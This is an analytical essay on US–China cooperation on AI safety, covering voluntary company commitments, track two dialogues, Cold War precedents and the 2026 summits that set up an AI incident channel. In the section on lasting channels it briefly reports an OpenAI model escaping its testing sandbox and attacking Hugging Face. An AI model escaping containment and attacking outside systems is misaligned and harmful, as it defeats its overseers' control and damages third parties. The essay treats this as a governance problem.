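Chinese companies have taken up red-teaming more readily than stopping rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined around the time of the Paris summit. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments released by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that some of the language was identical to that of the Seoul commitments. The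 companies promised to red-team their models and be open about what the models can and can't do. They went further than the Seoul signatories on protecting data and infrastructure, and on safety measures for open-source projects.

The Seoul text, however, centers on red lines. MLex (2025) quotes its strictest provision, which requires a company that cannot keep risks below its own thresholds to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Chinese commitments emphasize such limits much less. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI.

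Signing safety commitments has not reliably led companies to follow them, in China or elsewhere. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, all of which had signed one set of commitments or the other.

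The exchange Huang proposed did not happen either. Chinese industry adapted the Seoul text and presented it as a domestic initiative, which Singer considers a familiar Chinese way of adopting foreign ideas. This route has the advantage of not depending on good relations with Washington, but Beijing received nothing in return for the promises, so it has nothing to lose if companies break them.

Some Chinese developers have recently been more cautious than their promises require. Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and curbs on the cyberattack abilities of Moonshot's Kimi in October. A good scaling policy would sometimes require such decisions, but these were voluntary, and the developers can choose differently next time.

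### Compatible standards and lasting channels

Huang's third proposal was to make the two countries' safety rules similar. A treaty would take more trust than either government had in 2024. But if regulators in both countries already tested for the same dangers in similar ways, a later agreement would only have to join the two systems. Huang said this would keep the "activation energy" (the effort needed to get started) low.

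The two countries had a fair amount of agreement to build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. But they measured only what governments and companies wrote, and Trump rescinded one of their main American documents, Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025, which made it harder to harmonise the two countries' rules.

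Testing methods have since moved closer together. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory ran evaluations on Inspect, software from Britain's safety institute. A year later, CnAISDA gathered more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai to discuss evaluation and the mutual recognition of standards. Graylin found that several people at the same conference, unprompted, supported an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work.

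Official standards have developed more slowly. Officials began turning the TC260 standard Huang had quoted into a more authoritative national one, but their first draft left out the long-term risks. TC260 has kept working on the subject and released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. China Daily reported that the second version offered guidance on classifying and countering risks. Such guidance helps researchers agree on what to test, but companies don't have to pass the tests.

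Huang's most important long-term goal was to keep the US and China talking. He thought people could usually see only a year or two ahead in AI. In 2024 researchers were getting better at testing models for dangerous abilities, but Huang expected new problems, such as how to govern AI agents, which act on their own, and whether human-level AI would need "circuit breakers". Agents soon became a problem. By the 2026 Shanghai conference, Triolo was describing how an OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An agreement limited to the risks of 2024 might not have covered this, but the two governments could at least discuss it if they had a working channel.

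Disputes over other issues can also close a channel. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gave examples in ChinaTalk in September 2026. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Huang wanted many overlapping contacts partly because relations are volatile, but one political decision in Beijing can close several of them at once.

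### Safety with China, ethics with the G7

Huang told 80,000 Hours that talking to Beijing about safety, races and emergencies was very important, but that having a constructive conversation with it about ethics was really challenging. He thought democracies should coordinate on ethics and rights among themselves, in forums such as the G7 group of rich countries. A small group whose members trust one another can act faster and agree on stricter rules. The United Nations is slower, but it gives poorer countries a say in how the world balances AI's risks against sharing its benefits.

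Huang expected this to produce a "big institutional soup" of bodies that compete and cooperate. Neither climate change nor nuclear weapons had come under a single authority, and he saw no reason to expect one for AI. He also thought nobody could predict geopolitics or the technology well enough to design one. The danger is that some problems will be handled by none of these bodies, so Huang wanted even rival institutions to be connected, especially for use in a crisis.

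In July 2026 the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Later that month 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues describe its programme as mainly training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it serves access much more than security. In submissions to the UN dialogue, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put building up their own AI capacity first. That supports Huang's view that safety needs its own forum.

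Safety is hard to keep separate from ethics. CnAISDA's founding initiative calls for cooperation against AI misuse, such as terrorism, organised crime, disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. A Western negotiator who agrees to fight "misuse" could end up endorsing censorship. Negotiators would have to name particular dangers, such as help with making pathogens, and avoid the general term.

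### What thirteen experts thought

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI safety. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who worked on AI safety or in track two dialogues. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that talks would make meaningful progress) and on its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

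The former officials and the track two group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China. The other was using new AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

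When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, these topics came out ahead:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk.

The first three are close to the passage on terrorists that Huang picked out in 2023. Kimmel explains, much as Huang did, that experts can discuss these threats technically and that the two governments' interests generally align. Kimmel suggests a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and then moves to technical cooperation. Huang's contact point and common standards would be useful to such a group.

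The poll covered thirteen people, recruited through Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap between diplomats and safety researchers is. But the gap is a reason to be careful with Huang's optimism, since he was helping to run a track two dialogue in 2024. The former officials had seen more promises fail. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving its companies an advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A promise to run a named test and publish the result would be easier to check, which is an argument for the more technical items on Huang's list.

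### Could safety work help a rival?

Safety research can also pass on useful capabilities. A good test of whether a model helps with bioweapons has to contain dangerous knowledge to distinguish dangerous answers from useless ones. Red-teamers who share their methods reveal ways to break a model's safeguards. Alignment research makes a model better at doing what its owner wants, even if that owner is an army. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry about improving China's dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. One of CnAISDA's founding members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

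This objection is strong only against some kinds of cooperation. Two governments reveal almost nothing by naming a contact or agreeing on how to report an accident, but they reveal more by testing models together. Fixing open-source software together may be the riskiest, because a list of unrepaired flaws also shows ways to break in. Yet this was one of only two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought likely to succeed.

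Huang pointed to the Cold War, when the United States tried to share permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They make accidents less likely without making the weapons more powerful. Much AI safety work is harder to separate from the capabilities of the system it protects, so the precedent supports sharing some techniques but doesn't show which ones.

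The United States can also learn from safety talks. Former US officials told Chow in July 2026 that the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Now that Chinese models have nearly caught up, American experts have more to gain from Chinese laboratories' findings than they did in 2024.

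## What did Huang expect from summits and unofficial dialogues?

Huang valued summits for getting governments to start talking, and unofficial meetings for working out the details. He expected the talks to get harder once they reached the issues each government cared about most.

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration later that day. According to Henshall, the former British prime minister Liz Truss had criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China, and Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

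Wu raised two grievances in the speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which had helped Chinese developers but which some people in the West were starting to oppose. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, Huang's co-author, took this as a reference to chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

Huang told 80,000 Hours in July 2024 that the declaration was "incredibly helpful" and that people shouldn't underrate how hard it was to get Wu and Raimondo on stage together to discuss risks to humanity. But he thought AI diplomacy was in "somewhat of a honeymoon period", in which governments were discussing how AI might do harm without having worked out what this meant for their core interests. AI was also a new subject, so they could discuss it while talks on climate or security were stalled. Huang wanted them to do as much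 as possible before that period ended.

The goodwill at Bletchley was never complete, since Wu was already complaining about chips. But no government there had to give up a model, a weapon or a market for the sake of safety, and Huang expected that test to come later.

Huang also worried that governments would keep up a dialogue on AI for its own sake, which could "hollow it out". He proposed discussing well-defined problems that could lead to specific actions. For example, two delegations can agree that AI should stay under human control without committing to do anything, whereas discussing which accidents they must report to each other, and how quickly, would produce either a list or a clear disagreement.

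This advice conflicts slightly with Huang's other long-term aim of keeping the two countries talking whatever happened. He wanted contacts to be in place when a serious harm arose or when a policy needed a lot of political capital. A meeting that produces nothing else can still maintain those contacts if the same people keep attending, but it's hard to tell before a crisis whether it has done so.

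### How track two works

Think tanks, universities and charities, rather than governments, usually start track two dialogues. Huang said that each has its own theory of how it will bring about change, and he described three of these theories.

Some dialogues bring researchers together to develop a shared understanding of the risks. Huang thought this could matter a great deal in China, where the government had little expertise of its own and scholars were helping to shape the law. Other dialogues address one policy question, such as military AI or biosecurity, and include former officials who still know the people in office. If the participants work out the details in advance, the discussion can move to track 1.5 and then into government policy. A third kind brings together senior figures from companies and governments, who may produce no document but build norms about what is acceptable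 and learn whom to call in an emergency.

Huang's example of detailed policy work was a series of talks on AI that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had held with Chinese experts for four or five years. Brookings's Chinese partner is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Huang credited the talks with "really good progress" on defining military AI systems and on helping the two sides see risky deployments the same way. Shared definitions don't commit either army to anything, but without them a promise about "autonomous weapons" would mean little, because the two armies could use the term for different things.

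His other example was what he called the Ditchley Declaration, which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at an English country house just before Bletchley. Huang described it as "a commitment, or at least a will," to spend a third of a company's research budget on safety. It expressed a will but was not a commitment, because the scientists called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and no developer promised to do it. Andrew Yao and his co-authors asked companies for the same share in their paper that month, so the meeting is good evidence that eminent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the figure, but not that anyone who controlled a company's budget did.

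Huang was helping to run a US–China track two dialogue on AI. When Luisa Rodriguez asked about its goals, he said only that he hoped he could say more soon. Such secrecy lets participants speak freely, but outsiders have to take the value of the talks largely on trust.

### Can enemies cooperate on one thing?

Drexel and Robert Trager disagreed about this in TIME two days after the summit began. Drexel relied on the diplomats' complaint that China puts the rivalry ahead of shared concerns, and gave climate change, space debris and biological risks as examples. Drexel was also suspicious of the friendlier signs, because joining the safety discussion might at least give China time to work on its own AI.

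Trager's counterexample was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed while they were enemies. Both already had the bomb, and they gave up very little because the treaty mostly stopped other countries from getting it. A US–China agreement to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists would work the same way, but an agreement to slow down their own laboratories would require both countries to restrict themselves.

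Drexel's complaint also implies that China will respond to US chip policy by withdrawing from safety talks. So far it has not done so consistently. China came to Bletchley two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, and in November 2026 Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened them again. But attending takes little commitment, and Drexel's diplomats were complaining about what happens afterwards.

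Huang offered three precedents of his own from the Cold War and admitted that they were imperfect.

In the first, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured its yield, meaning the energy it released. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments could not agree on how to measure yields, and the treaty came into force only in 1990. Huang misremembered the experiment, saying that the two superpowers verified each other's nuclear stockpiles and made sure that there were no nuclear tests.

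What actually happened supports Huang's argument better than his account of it does. Scientists from rival countries worked on a narrow measurement problem and solved enough of it to help bring a stalled treaty into force. But the nuclear problem was much easier. Yield is a single physical quantity, while an AI model's measured abilities depend partly on how skilfully testers prompt it and which tools they give it, so two honest teams can test the same model and disagree. The experiment also took place fourteen years after the treaty was signed, in the last years of the Cold War, when relations were already improving.

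The second precedent was American help after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Huang said only that the United States "offered" assistance. Moscow turned down the official offer but let in an American bone-marrow specialist, Robert Gale, to treat victims, which is a point in favour of unofficial contacts. A more useful legacy is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which countries adopted five months after the explosion. The Soviet Union had kept quiet until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. A company whose model escapes or attacks somebody's network has the same motive to keep quiet, and outsiders may have no way to detect the incident.

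Huang's last precedent, the attempt to share safety locks for nuclear weapons, requires the least trust. Americans are safer if Soviet missiles can't go off by accident, even if Moscow gives nothing in return. Such cooperation can survive a bad relationship because neither side has to wait for the other to reciprocate.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Government talks have since tested Huang's expectations. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with that agreement, but adds that the two sides did not formally discuss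 AI risks again for two years.

It is not clear why the talks stalled. The two delegations had brought different complaints to Geneva, and this is a more likely reason than the change of US administration in January 2025, because there had been no second round in the eight months before that. This is an inference, however. The nuclear agreement was about as narrow and well defined as Huang could have wished. It also required neither government to give up much, because neither had shown any wish to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

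Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, but the Chinese announcement did not describe the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks and said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, which is close to Trager's precedent. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

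The talks took four months to begin. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York on 20 September, in meetings that covered AI, trade and rare earths. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, was the other American lead on China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026).

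The people in charge of AI safety talks are mainly finance and trade officials. This brings AI safety to people close to both leaders, which a meeting of technical experts would not do. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the safety talks, and Huang wanted contacts that would survive such disputes.

Within days, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had settled on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's account, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in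 *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

The substance was left for November. People involved on the Chinese side said that September had been too rushed for specifics, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the negotiators to take up these questions:

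- What counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must a government report, how soon, and with what information?
- What happens if it fails to report one?
- How can other countries have a say?

Most of this is the kind of agenda Huang asked for. The question about failing to report is the most demanding, because it would mean setting consequences for not reporting. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

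After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had instead agreed on military AI, and that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with it, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

How much further depends on the wording, which Bessent changed within the same interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The first phrase would rule out the fast but unreliable weapon that Huang feared, but the second might not, because a single drone firing is hardly a major action.

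Other parts of the summit went less well. Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

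Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due in November. As of early December, there seem to be no reports that it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Huang's honeymoon may end over open models. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected the September talks to cover models that anyone can download. Once a company publishes such a model, terrorists can download it too. But the best open models are now Chinese, and Wu already defended open release at Bletchley. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, favours cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. A serious agreement on proliferation would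 therefore require China to give up something it values.

### Did the unofficial talks help?

The best evidence that unofficial dialogues influenced governments is that what track two experts proposed resembles what governments later agreed. Xiao Qian works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has worked with Brookings for years. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the two governments had agreed to the incident channel, and Bessent was promising the exchanges on testing.

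Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, into the 2024 agreement and to add detailed procedures for assessing risk. Neither had happened by December.

The resemblance doesn't show that track two dialogues influenced the official talks. Officials could have taken the idea of an AI hotline from the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. American AI executives were also calling for coordination with China on safety standards, as Curi and Caputo noted. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a core participant in track two talks before describing the November agenda, which shows that participants were close to the discussion, but not that negotiators used their work.

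Stronger evidence would be a statement from an official crediting a particular dialogue, or a government text that borrows from one. Both are hard to find because track two dialogues, including Huang's own, are confidential.
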